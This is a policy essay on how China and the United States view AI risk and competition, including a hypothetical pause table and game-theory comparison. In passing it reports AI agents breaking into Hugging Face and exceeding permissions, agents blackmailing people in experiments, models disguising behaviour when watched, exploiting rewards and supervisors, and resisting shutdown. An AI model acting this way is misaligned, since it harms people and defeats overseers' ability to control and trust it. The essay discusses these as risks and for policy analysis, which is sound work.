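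Other articles in Party media show how freely writers can discuss this subject. In January, People's Daily published a conversation with the safety researcher Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test, Zhong Yan wrote on Qiushi's website that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk. The article quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, as well as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people are projecting their own behavior onto machines.

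In September Gu Yekai took a different view in People's Daily, writing that AI has no will of its own and that its effects depend on who uses it and for what. But Gu also warned that AI could run wild, like a horse without reins. On December 1, two weeks after the Qiushi article, People's Daily published a piece by Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang listed loss of control among the risks and proposed monitoring, audit records and human backup for high-risk systems, but didn't mention human survival or suggest slowing down.

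Sheehan and the objectors can both be right, since he is describing the language and they are describing the policy. If the leadership has adopted Qing Yuan's view, other Party writers should start to repeat the warning about human survival, and regulators should start to ask about research on self-improvement. Two or three weeks is too soon to expect much of either. Regulators would have something to regulate, though, since jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea."

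The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at Anthropic describe. They may still want to lead. But if AI could threaten everyone, as Qing Yuan writes, an American accident would hurt China too, and coming second would not protect it. A leader who believed this would have reason to fear AI and a hasty race, and to want both countries to be careful.

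The one advantage of coming second would be the chance to learn from the leader's mistakes. Chinese labs already hope to benefit from American safety research in this way. The follower could learn from small accidents, but not from one that killed everyone.

### Mass unemployment

If AI can do most jobs, companies will need fewer workers. People who lose their wages spend less, which would further reduce China's already weak demand, and some may protest. The Party's claim to rule rests partly on rising living standards, so China could succeed at AI and still have a political crisis.

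The Chinese warnings about jobs come mostly from advisers such as Cai Fang, who don't decide policy. The latest Five-Year Plan treats job losses as something to manage while China adopts AI quickly.

Some Party writers see fear of AI as a risk in itself. Yang Jianlei, one of three experts the Party magazine Hongqi Wengao invited to write about AI for its June issue, treats panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang says AI will free people from heavy, dull and dangerous work without making their labor worthless. China's shrinking workforce makes this easier to believe, but many young graduates there can't find jobs, which makes it harder.

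None of this is a reason to fear winning. Chinese factories and offices could replace workers with American or Chinese AI, and if the AI were American, more of the profits would go abroad. Someone who feared unemployment would want companies to adopt AI more slowly, but AI Plus is meant to speed up adoption.

### Provoking the United States

The most dangerous time for China in an AI race would be just before it won. If China were close to building AI that could do most human work or defeat any military, the American government might decide that it had to act before China succeeded. It could attack Chinese data centers with malicious software, impose much harsher sanctions or, at worst, start a war.

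Americans developed this argument largely by thinking about the opposite case, in which the United States seeks the lead and China responds. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* summarizes a 2025 paper by Schmidt, the former head of Google, with Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks. They warned that if the United States tried to gain exclusive control of superintelligence, China might retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack. They wrote that a crash program rests on the mistaken assumption that rivals will accept a permanent imbalance, or the risk that AI kills everyone, rather than try to prevent either.

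*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by the blogger thezvi, explains why a government might strike first. (MAIM, or mutual assured AI malfunction, is a standoff in which each country can sabotage the other's AI projects.) If AI can do most jobs, a country's economic power will depend on how much AI it can run. AI might also produce weapons that make nuclear deterrence useless. A government whose rival is about to get superintelligence can't know what will happen, but it may expect to be too weak to respond later.

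A Chinese strategist could easily apply the same reasoning to an American attack on China. But outsiders have only inferred from American writing that leaders in Beijing fear a lead for this reason. The inference also assumes that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival. If China instead gained ground gradually, by selling more AI and using it in more factories, the United States would have no obvious moment to attack.

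Chinese officials describe American punishment as already happening. Chen's fourth risk is that countries with an advantage in AI use blacklists and technology controls, in the name of national security, to hold others back. Losing the race hasn't protected China from sanctions, and a country that led in both AI and chips would suffer less from them. But a country that is far behind gives its rival little reason to risk sabotage or war.

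Of the five arguments, this one gives China the best reason to fear victory itself. It would also justify secrecy, or stopping just short of a lead, but China's leading labs publish most of their models.

### Exhausting China

The Soviet Union spent a much larger share of its economy on the military than the United States did, and its economy was smaller. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to its collapse. Washington could similarly draw China into a race to build ever larger data centers and AI weapons, and China could try to keep up by spending money it needs for pensions and local government debts.

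That is a reason to fear racing rather than winning. Winning would presumably make the race less of a burden, so China would suffer most from a long contest that neither side won.

The Chinese analysts who called the Third Offset Strategy a trap suspected something like this, but they were writing about American military plans before the current AI boom. Outsiders are again inferring that the Soviet comparison applies to China's AI policy today, although any Party official of Xi's generation would be familiar with it.

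Chinese writers want to avoid matching American spending. Yang criticizes the West's "brute-force aesthetics," meaning its habit of piling up computing power and electricity, and wants China to find a more efficient path. But Yang sounds more confident than afraid, and counts the world's largest electricity system among China's advantages.

The comparison with the Soviet Union has other weaknesses. Chinese technology companies spend far less on AI than their American competitors, and China's economy is much larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy was. Missiles also earned the Soviet Union very little, whereas Chinese planners expect AI to make factories more productive. If AI adds little to growth, as some Chinese economists suspect, the comparison will be stronger.

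### Why Beijing would want to win

Despite these fears, China has strong reasons to want a lead, most obviously security. Chen writes that whoever uses algorithms to see in more detail, judge better and strike more precisely can take the initiative on the battlefield. The two models he names as cyber threats are American, and a country with equally capable models could use them to find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

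Growth is another reason. Chen quotes Xi's hope that AI will bring an "overall rise in productivity." Gu reports that more than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers now use AI and that the core of the "smart economy" has passed 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan set 1 trillion yuan as the 2030 target for the core AI industry, though it may define that industry differently from Gu's "smart economy" core.

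A lead would also free China from American pressure and bring prestige. Yang complains that other countries can still cut off China's supply of advanced training chips and that foreign companies control the most popular software for building AI. Yang is more worried that Chinese researchers are good at improving other people's inventions but have produced few of the main theoretical breakthroughs. This leaves China awkwardly chasing others each time the technology changes, and Yang thinks the country must move from following to leading.

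Some Party writers are openly afraid of losing. In August, Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong, researchers at a Fujian center for the study of Xi's thought, wrote in People's Daily that AI was increasingly a winner-takes-all contest. Once developers and customers have built their work around one company's products, they find it hard to leave, so a country that is one step slow may lose the initiative. They also warned that speed without stability is reckless, because an accident could wipe out the gains, and concluded that China needs both.

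These reasons come from a minister and from articles that Party editors chose to publish, while two of the five arguments for fearing victory rely mainly on outsiders' reasoning. The leaders may still have such fears. An official who wants China to lead can quote Xi in support, but one who privately thought China should avoid winning would have little to gain by saying so.

### American calls to slow down

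In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to "pace the frontier," and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, agreed. Beijing rejected American calls to slow down and, according to Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, dismissed the week's warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering."

Some people in China see such calls as a way to hold the country back. The suspicion makes most sense for an agreement that limits both countries. If everyone stopped at today's level, American companies would keep their lead and China would lose the chance to overtake them. An agreement could also give American inspectors a reason to examine Chinese labs. A slowdown by American companies alone would instead give Chinese labs time to catch up.

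Chen's complaint about export controls helps explain the suspicion. If Washington has already used national security to justify keeping chips from China, a Chinese official may expect it to use safety the same way. Chen himself doesn't make this argument about proposals to slow down.

People can reject an American proposal and still believe that AI is dangerous. Zhong Yan took the Hugging Face break-in as proof that the American approach pays too little attention to safety, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the right response. In July Xinhua had likewise said that keeping AI safe and controllable didn't mean putting shackles on its development. On this view, the Americans caused much of the danger and shouldn't decide how fast China moves.

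Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, favors winning markets in other countries. China could do this without building superintelligence first, which would make success less frightening at home and in Washington. Cheap models that anyone can download suit this strategy, as does Beijing's promise to share AI with poorer countries. In Qiushi, Qing Yuan complains of inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. The same figures show that many countries still have to get their AI from somewhere else.

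## What do Americans get wrong about Chinese thinking on AI, and why?

Americans misread Chinese thinking on AI in opposite ways. Some think Xi is driving a united country toward superintelligence. Others think China wants only practical uses of AI and ignores both frontier AI and its dangers. Each view is based on something true, so people who correct one often adopt the other.

### Does Xi run AI policy himself?

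On a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, Matt Sheehan said the most persistent American misconception about AI in China is that Xi personally dictates AI policy and the direction of Chinese AI companies. The host, Tristan Harris, said people believe this because Xi runs the Party, which runs China, so from the outside Xi seems to run everything.

For evidence, Sheehan traces the ideas in Chinese regulations back to whoever first proposed them. The rules on synthetic media grew out of a debate about deepfakes. Tencent had invested heavily in games and entertainment that used similar technology, and it disliked the word "deepfake". It published reports that promoted the name "deep synthesis" and described the technology's benefits. Officials adopted the term, and it became the title of the regulation. Sheehan thinks Tencent's campaign also affected how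 regulators wrote the rules, though the final text still put new duties on companies.

Xi still matters a great deal. Sheehan calls senior leaders "the ultimate backstop," because they can stop anything they know about and oppose. The Strategist credits Xi with making AI a strategic priority and pushing for speed. These accounts are compatible, since Xi can decide AI is important without having an opinion on how to design a large model or word a rule about deepfakes.

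### Does China act as one body?

VandeHei wrote in September 2026 that Chinese officials want AI use they can "monitor and steer at every level of their economy," and many probably do. But in 2018 Ding listed the idea that China's approach is "top-down and monolithic" as one of four myths about the country's AI. More recent work agrees, including Yu's *China's Approach to AI* (2026), which uses the phrase "managed pluralism."

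Computing power is a good test of how much control the Chinese government has, because a government that controlled everything could gather the country's chips in one place. At the Beijing panel in March 2024, an audience member asked whether China could do this to achieve a major breakthrough. According to Bit Wise's translation, Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, replied that it might have been possible under the planned economy of a few decades earlier but would be very difficult now. A new government agency was already working on a national computing network, so Xue was doubting a project the state had begun.

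### Do both countries want to reach the same point?

In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded the claim was just a sales pitch. China did publish its national AI plan that year, but the research money that followed was modest and scattered.

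Kyle Chan argues in a Brookings commentary that Chinese companies are racing to make AI efficient, get it adopted worldwide, and build it into physical products. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, much of it for data centers, while Chinese labs have worked on running good models with less memory. Developers have now downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself.

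Chan acknowledges that necessity explains part of this, since Chinese companies can't buy as many chips as American ones. They might spend like Americans if they could. The Chinese government's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip is therefore better evidence. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected the first country with AGI to win everything would have bought all the chips it could.

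Sheehan gave Harris a similar argument. If a country has few chips and wants to concentrate them on one great project, it won't tell officials everywhere to use AI in hospitals and factories, because those uses need chips too. Harris objected that China had started tracking the passports of DeepSeek's employees, as a government might with nuclear scientists. Sheehan conceded that he couldn't rule out a secret data center in a bunker in western China. Selina Xu, a technology analyst on the same podcast, thought that intelligence agencies and Nvidia would notice anyone smuggling in enough chips for such a project.

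### Mistaking plans for results

Chinese plans set large targets in confident language, and American readers sometimes read them as accounts of what China has done or will certainly do. Another myth Ding identified was that China was winning the AI arms race. This belief became common after China's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030. Ding scored countries out of 100 on their chips, data, research and AI companies. China got 17 and the United States got 33, with China ahead only in data. The index used rough substitutes for things that are hard to measure, and Ding called it a first attempt, but a gap that wide was hard to reconcile with the belief that China was winning.

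In a newer example, VandeHei says China has a "clear" goal to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. That is a reasonable reading of the AI Plus target for smart devices and AI agents, but the goal isn't clear, because even specialists disagree about what the 90 percent measures.

The same caution applies to the official hope that AI-related industries will exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, which Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* advises treating as an ambition, not a forecast. Chinese officials win promotion partly by meeting targets, so later reports of success, such as the planning agency's figures for AI use in industry, also deserve some doubt.

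### Is China uninterested in frontier AI?

Specialists trying to correct the race story sometimes overcorrected. Right after warning that outsiders can't know what China's top leaders think, Xu told Harris, "They aren't trying to build AGI. They're trying to make a profit." A few minutes later, she described DeepSeek as a believer in AGI. The Center for Humane Technology highlighted that quote about profit in its transcript but neither qualification.

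Xu and Transformer both point out that the AI Plus document never mentions AGI. The omission reflects the program's purpose, which is to get hospitals and factories to use AI. Such a plan is an unlikely place to announce a research goal, and the Five-Year Plan did mention AGI seven months later.

Interest in AGI was already easy to find among Chinese researchers. At the same 2024 panel where Xue spoke, Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said that "the current goal in AI is AGI." He also argued that larger models trained on more data would keep improving, and suggested that doubters had never built one. Li Hang of ByteDance partly disagreed, and saw more opportunity for China in applications. An American who heard only one of them would have concluded either that China was chasing AGI or that it wanted useful products.

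The labs' interest has since become more obvious. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. Liang Wenfeng had already told DeepSeek's investors that AGI was the goal.

### The Axios article and the Party press

VandeHei's article, *Inside China's mind on AI*, is a useful test because it gets much right. Axios published it on September 24, 2026, the day Xi met Trump in Washington. VandeHei explains that China puts more emphasis on using AI than on being first, and that Beijing hopes AI will help with an aging population and weak demand at home. He concludes that China isn't very alarmed by the loss of office jobs or by "humanity-ending rogue AI", and that the regime worries most about AI that threatens its own rule.

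The claim about rogue AI was already wrong when it appeared. People's Daily had discussed the dangers of superintelligence in January, and Xi had called for preventing loss of control in July. The claim became harder to defend over the next two months.

On November 5 the Party newspaper Guangming Daily published an essay by Fan Yaolin on what kind of AGI people need. Fan works at a cybersecurity research center under the industry ministry. He wrote that society needs AGI, but not one whose abilities are general and whose behavior nobody can govern. He rejected building AGI first and adding safeguards later. A model that can detect that it is being trained or watched may disguise its behavior, and a model that learns to exploit flaws in its rewards may later exploit the people supervising it. Defenders have to block every route around a safeguard because an attacker needs only one. Fan therefore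 wanted safety built into AI the way load-bearing walls are built into a house.

Later that month Fang Binxing, an engineer widely known as the father of China's internet censorship system, proposed four limits on AI at a Beijing conference on large models, Guangming Online reported. Under his proposal, AI may make plans, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but it may not rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, set up a loop that keeps acquiring more resources, or widen its own permissions. Fang saw no evidence that AI is conscious and didn't think that mattered. If an AI agent gives its goal more weight than its constraints, he argued, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get around it.

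Between these two, on November 16, Qiushi printed its warning about an intelligence explosion. On November 27 its website ran a shortened version of part of that article and kept the sentence about human survival. Because both versions came from the same journal, the second adds little evidence of a new policy. Still, an editor who thought the sentence was a mistake could easily have cut it.

None of these writers proposed slowing down. A companion piece on Qiushi's website the same day called for keeping AI under human control and drawing red lines, but also for giving industry room to experiment. It suggested that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, which is probably not where people would start if they thought extinction was close.

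VandeHei is therefore right about which danger the Party puts first, but the Party worries about the other one too. Some Party writing supports his view, and an American who read only that writing could honestly come to share it. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in Hongqi Wengao that AI is not a mysterious "digital life," has no will of its own, and remains a tool for production.

His claim about jobs is also too strong. VandeHei himself reports youth unemployment of 19 percent and calls angry young people with powerful AI tools a threat to the Party's power. *Mandate of AI*, a newsletter essay, points out that AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan both address AI's effect on work. Both plans cover it briefly and treat job losses as manageable, so it would be fairer to say that Beijing has noticed the problem and decided to go ahead.

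A New York Times story by Lily Kuo made a similar mistake that week. It appeared in Singapore as The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Kuo wrote that while Silicon Valley fears unstoppable AI, Beijing could simply pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. The story is right that many people in China find American predictions of doom remote. But Fang, who has spent much of his career on the systems that control China's internet, expects some AI agents to resist being stopped.

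Chinese concern about AI safety is also older than these articles. The fourth myth Ding rejected in 2018 was that China hardly discussed the subject. In a 2017 book, Tencent's research institute had examined the Asilomar principles, guidelines that AI researchers drew up in California, and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. In 2024 Sheehan wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, though it was still linked to competition and technological progress. According to ChinaTalk, the association China launched in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes planned to set "early warning thresholds" for AI that might threaten human existence.

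Much of this concern is based on American evidence. Fang cited the OpenAI agents that exceeded their permissions and experiments in which AI agents blackmailed people. Fan named no source for his warning about disguised behavior, but American labs had published research on the same problem. Chinese fears are partly derivative in this respect, and American readers should recognize them easily.

### How well do the two countries read each other?

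Few Americans are learning to read Chinese sources. The Institute of International Education counted about 11,600 Americans studying in China in the 2018–19 academic year and fewer than 500 in 2022–23, when the country was just reopening after the pandemic. American universities had about 290,000 Chinese students in 2022–23. The Modern Language Association found that enrollment in Chinese courses at American colleges fell by about 14 percent between 2016 and 2021, to roughly 46,000. These counts are several years old, and the number of Americans in China has probably risen since. They are also better evidence of the supply of future specialists than of what officials in Washington know today.

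How much each country translates is harder to measure. Bit Wise observed in 2024 that English-speaking audiences seldom engage with Chinese thinkers on AI, although Chinese outlets are quick to translate Western ones. Chinese outlets are still quick. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, arguing that AI is a new kind of mind and that no lab has solved the problem of controlling it. Four days later, 观察者网 published a long account of the essay, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"), which compared AI researchers to gardeners in a giant greenhouse who can't fully explain what they have grown.

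One article is weak evidence of what people in China read, but the Lancaster University study found the same attention to America in Chinese military writing. Chinese engineers also have a practical reason to follow American work, because much of the best research in their field is in English.

Machine translation should have reduced the language problem by now. Anyone can get a rough English version of a Qiushi article in seconds, and Bit Wise translated the Beijing panel by machine, checking the result by hand only for obvious errors. But readers can't tell from a translation alone whether an article represents the leadership's views or only its author's. And when software translates *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "AGI," they may not realize that the term has another meaning.

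Some Chinese sources have become harder for foreigners to access. In 2023 CNKI, the database that both studies of Chinese military writing had used, cut off many foreign institutions from dissertations, conference papers and other collections. The most important discussions were never public. Foreigners know what Liang told DeepSeek's investors only because someone leaked it. There has been no such leak of what Politburo members say to one another about AI.

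Some American and Chinese experts get around these obstacles by meeting. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, reports that unofficial dialogues have quietly continued despite the tension between the governments. The participants discuss loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats, and spend some of their time agreeing on what words mean. People who already know the other country fairly well probably benefit most from these meetings.

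### Seeing America in China

Better translations don't correct mirror-imaging, the assumption that others think as you do. Sheehan told Harris that the founders of the leading American labs believed from the start that AGI was coming, would soon turn into superintelligence, and would bring either enormous benefits or human extinction. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk gave Thompson what he called a "hot take," that the people building AI in the West grew up on science fiction about life after AGI, such as Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, and think they are building that future.

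Someone who believes that AGI will decide everything will find it hard to imagine a government that knows about AGI, disagrees about its importance, and cares more about factories. That leaves them to conclude that China is either racing in secret or hasn't yet understood why AGI matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner chose the second explanation in Situational Awareness.

Harris compared the danger to the "missile gap." In the late 1950s American officials believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. According to Harris, the Soviets turned out to have four. Satellite photographs helped correct that mistake. Outsiders can also look for large data centers and estimate chip supplies, but they can't observe a government's intentions directly, so a mistaken belief about what China wants could last longer.

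### Who benefits from the race story?

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, calling this an open secret in Washington. The examples below come from the same article, though part of the last column is inference.

| Who | What they argued | What they wanted or stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 2018 | Limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind China | Lighter regulation |
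| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | The country that best integrates new technology into war-fighting wins | Military work, including a $249 million deal in 2022 |
| A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first | Tighter export controls, which also hold back Chinese competitors |
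| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser export controls and more chip sales |

Amodei and Nvidia used competition with China to argue for opposite policies. The idea of an AI race doesn't favor any one policy, so almost anyone in Washington can use it.

An argument can serve someone's interests and still be true. Amodei may be right about China even if export controls benefit Anthropic, and Transformer accepts that some people who describe AI as a race with China sincerely believe that it is one. Altman's 2017 claim fails because it lacks evidence, regardless of what he wanted.

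People who doubt the race story have interests too. Anyone who wants AI companies to slow down has a reason to say that China isn't racing, and specialists on China benefit when others think the country is hard to understand. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two research organizations that Transformer says helped persuade the Biden administration to compete with China over AGI, so its money has supported people on both sides of this argument.

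The story may also affect what happens in China. Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant complained that this opening made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

### Are China's ambitions plain from its own documents?

Some analysts think Americans' real mistake is explaining away what China says openly. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that people who call the Party indifferent to AGI misunderstand how its system works. The state builds computing centers, funds research and competitions, and sets standards for testing models. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are then supposed to put breakthroughs to wide use. Johnson concludes that the Party now considers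 AGI achievable and necessary.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects a Chinese AGI project to look like the Manhattan Project. If companies do the research and the state supplies what they need, there may be no single laboratory to find. Johnson's case has also become stronger since October 2025, because the Five-Year Plan has mentioned AGI and a state fund has invested in DeepSeek.

But the same division of labor would suit a government that only wanted better software for its factories. Johnson's most striking quotation, that AGI is a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, comes from Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming. He has an interest in promoting the company's shares, and his statement is better evidence of Alibaba's thinking than of the government's.

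Other Chinese writers are open about their ambition to win something else, namely customers. Di Dongsheng, a Renmin University professor, urges Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. In *China's AI Strategy*, he calls for a "land-grabbing" mentality.

Those who take the documents at face value are right that China's boasts and reassurances deserve equal suspicion, because the same censors and editors approve both. A reader who dismisses "win superiority" as propaganda should be just as wary when Xi tells foreign guests that AI should not be a solo performance.

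### What Chinese analysts get wrong about America

Chinese analysts have made similar mistakes despite reading closely. In an essay that a Beijing reading society published in September 2026, Zhou Li follows American and Chinese models down to their parameter counts and their scores on specialized tests. Yet Zhou says that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is pushing Stargate, the $500 billion data center venture, to secure the country's lead. OpenAI and its partners run Stargate as a private business. The mistake is understandable, because Trump announced Stargate at the White House, and in China the state probably would be behind a project of that size.

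But Zhou sees a deep contradiction within the American government over who should control AI. He notes reports that American forces used generative AI to choose targets in Iran, even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Chinese commentators also misjudge American motives. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was pulling ahead, according to Asia Times. They pointed to the 28 countries that had just joined China's new AI organization. Americans do talk about losing to China, but American companies had the best models at the time, and the agenda included the risks of the most advanced models, which had worried Washington since Mythos appeared in April.

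The suspicion that American safety warnings are a trick to hold China back resembles the older Chinese theory that the Third Offset Strategy was a hoax. Some American companies do have a commercial interest in limits on their Chinese competitors. But that interest does not easily explain why the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 while warning that AI could cause human extinction, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

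## What difference do these readings make to American policy?

People in the AI industry often cite China to explain why America can't slow down. Thompson keeps hearing the same four-step argument:

1. America must slow down before it builds AI that escapes human control.
2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. So America can't slow down.

If the first three steps are true, the fourth follows. In that case America can't do what it must to avoid disaster, so anyone who believes the first step has a strong reason to check the second and third.

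The first step combines a fear that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's survival with a remedy, slowing down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the fear seriously, but they cite a 2023 review whose author couldn't be very confident either that the threat is large or that there is none. Incidents since then, such as the Hugging Face break-in, have made the fear easier to understand. Slowing down helps only if researchers use the extra time to make AI safer. A company that used a pause to stockpile chips and ideas could make the following year more dangerous.

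American companies can stop training models whenever they like, so the second step is about how much the United States would lose by stopping alone. That depends on how far ahead the companies are, how fast China would catch up, and what China could do with a lead.

"China won't slow down" can mean that Beijing won't agree to a limit, or that Chinese AI would keep improving at the same speed whatever America did. The evidence that Beijing won't agree is fairly good. In September it rejected American calls to slow down, and some people in China suspect that a freeze would only preserve the American lead. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) argues that the two governments should talk, but that neither is ready to slow down. However, the US government wasn't offering to slow down itself, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to such an offer. The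 evidence that Chinese AI would improve just as fast regardless is much weaker, because Chinese labs follow American ones closely and may depend on having them to follow.

A Chinese official could make the same argument with the countries reversed, and would have plenty of evidence that America won't slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

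### What would happen if America paused for a year?

Suppose China is six months behind, which is at the short end of current estimates, and American labs stop improving their models for twelve months. The example below measures AI in months of normal American progress. It assumes that:

- the pause covers every American lab, including models they haven't released;
- China's chips, money and engineers stay the same;
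- American labs return to their old speed afterwards and learn nothing from Chinese models;
- a single number can describe how good a country's AI is.

If China is an independent racer, it improves at the normal American speed whatever America does. If it is a pure fast follower, it can only reproduce what American labs did six months earlier. If it is a follower that can also lead, it copies American labs until it catches up, then continues alone at a slower speed, assumed in the table to be half the American one.

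| Who is ahead? | Start of pause | Month 6 | Month 12 (pause ends) | Month 18 | Month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China as independent racer | America by 6 months | Level | China by 6 | China by 6 | China by 6 |
| China as pure fast follower | America by 6 months | Level | Level | America by 6 | America by 6 |
| China as follower that can lead | America by 6 months | Level | China by 3 | Level | America by 6 |

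In every case China catches up after six months. If China is racing independently, it then keeps going and stays ahead. If it can only follow, it has nothing left to copy, so it waits, and America regains its old lead within six months of restarting. If it has been following but is able to lead, it gets ahead for a while, but America overtakes it soon after month 18.

The three cases differ only in how fast Chinese labs would improve with nobody to follow, which the table sets at 100, 0 and 50 percent of American speed. Nobody knows the real figure, because Chinese labs have always had more advanced American models to study. Their original work on efficiency suggests that it is well above zero, while their shortage of chips suggests that it is below 100 percent. China is therefore probably closest to the 50 percent case, the follower that can lead, though that figure is only a guess.

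A pause might also change the number. Chinese companies that could no longer save money by copying might spend more on their own research, and investors might fund it if China had a chance to lead. But Chinese labs and officials might feel less urgency without new American models to fear. Alarm about the American model Mythos was one reason DeepSeek sought outside money in 2026.

The length of the pause matters as much as the kind of competitor China is. A six-month pause would let China draw level but not pass America in any of the three cases. Slowing down would lose less of America's lead than stopping for the same time. If American labs worked at half speed for a year, an independent racer would only just draw level. If China is really 12 to 18 months behind, as DeepSeek's founder told investors, America could stop for a year without falling behind even an independent racer. So America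 may be able to slow down somewhat even if China won't.

The assumption that America would learn nothing from Chinese models is probably too pessimistic. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American labs could study them closely and become fast followers themselves. The assumption that American labs would restart at their old speed is also uncertain. They might move faster with ideas saved up during the pause, or slower if researchers and investors had left.

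### Why "derivative" can support restraint or speed

If Chinese labs mostly follow American ones, America has a reason to show restraint. Slowing down at home would also slow China after a few months, without a treaty or inspections. Speeding up would give Chinese labs more to copy, so both countries would have dangerous AI sooner.

The same fact can support speed, because a company with a follower six months behind has to keep moving to stay ahead. An American who thinks China can't lead by itself may also conclude that America can win outright by moving quickly and giving Chinese labs less to copy. Companies could keep their methods secret and do more to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs.

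Both arguments start from the premise that China follows America. They differ over whether America's lead is worth more as time for safety research or as a way to win. Knowing more about China can't settle that question, because the answer depends on how dangerous AI is and what a lead would bring.

The effect on American policy also depends on the sense in which China's policy is derivative. The table depends heavily on whether Chinese labs need American methods, but not on whether the drafters of the 2017 plan borrowed from the Obama White House. If the Chinese government mainly reacts to what America does, Washington has to consider how Beijing would react to a pause, a sprint or a new sanction.

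Export controls also matter in this example. They slow the progress China could make alone, so America would give up less by pausing. That may be why someone like Dario Amodei can support both slower development and tighter controls without contradicting himself. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also cover overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If leading Chinese models are mostly trained in such data centers, the measures could slow Chinese labs more than another limit on chip sales to China itself. They also give those labs a stronger reason to stop depending on America.

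### Is this a prisoner's dilemma?

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, and both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Sheehan told Thompson that this dynamic between American labs and China is real.

In the AI version of the game, each country chooses whether to race or slow down. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how each country ranks the four possible outcomes. The rankings in the second column make it a stag hunt instead, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

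| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the other slows down | Best | Second best |
| Both slow down | Second best | Best |
| Both race | Third | Third |
| It slows down, the other races | Worst | Worst |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, because it brings a lead if the other slows down and avoids falling behind if the other races. Trust doesn't change this, since a country that was sure its rival would slow down would have even more to gain by racing. Slowing down becomes the better choice only if the payoffs change, for example through inspections that catch cheating and penalties that outweigh the gains from it.

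The stag hunt may describe AI better if racing is likely to produce machines that nobody can control. A lead would then be worth less than safety, and each country would prefer to slow down if it were confident that the other would too. Inspections would still matter, mainly to reassure each country that the other was slowing down.

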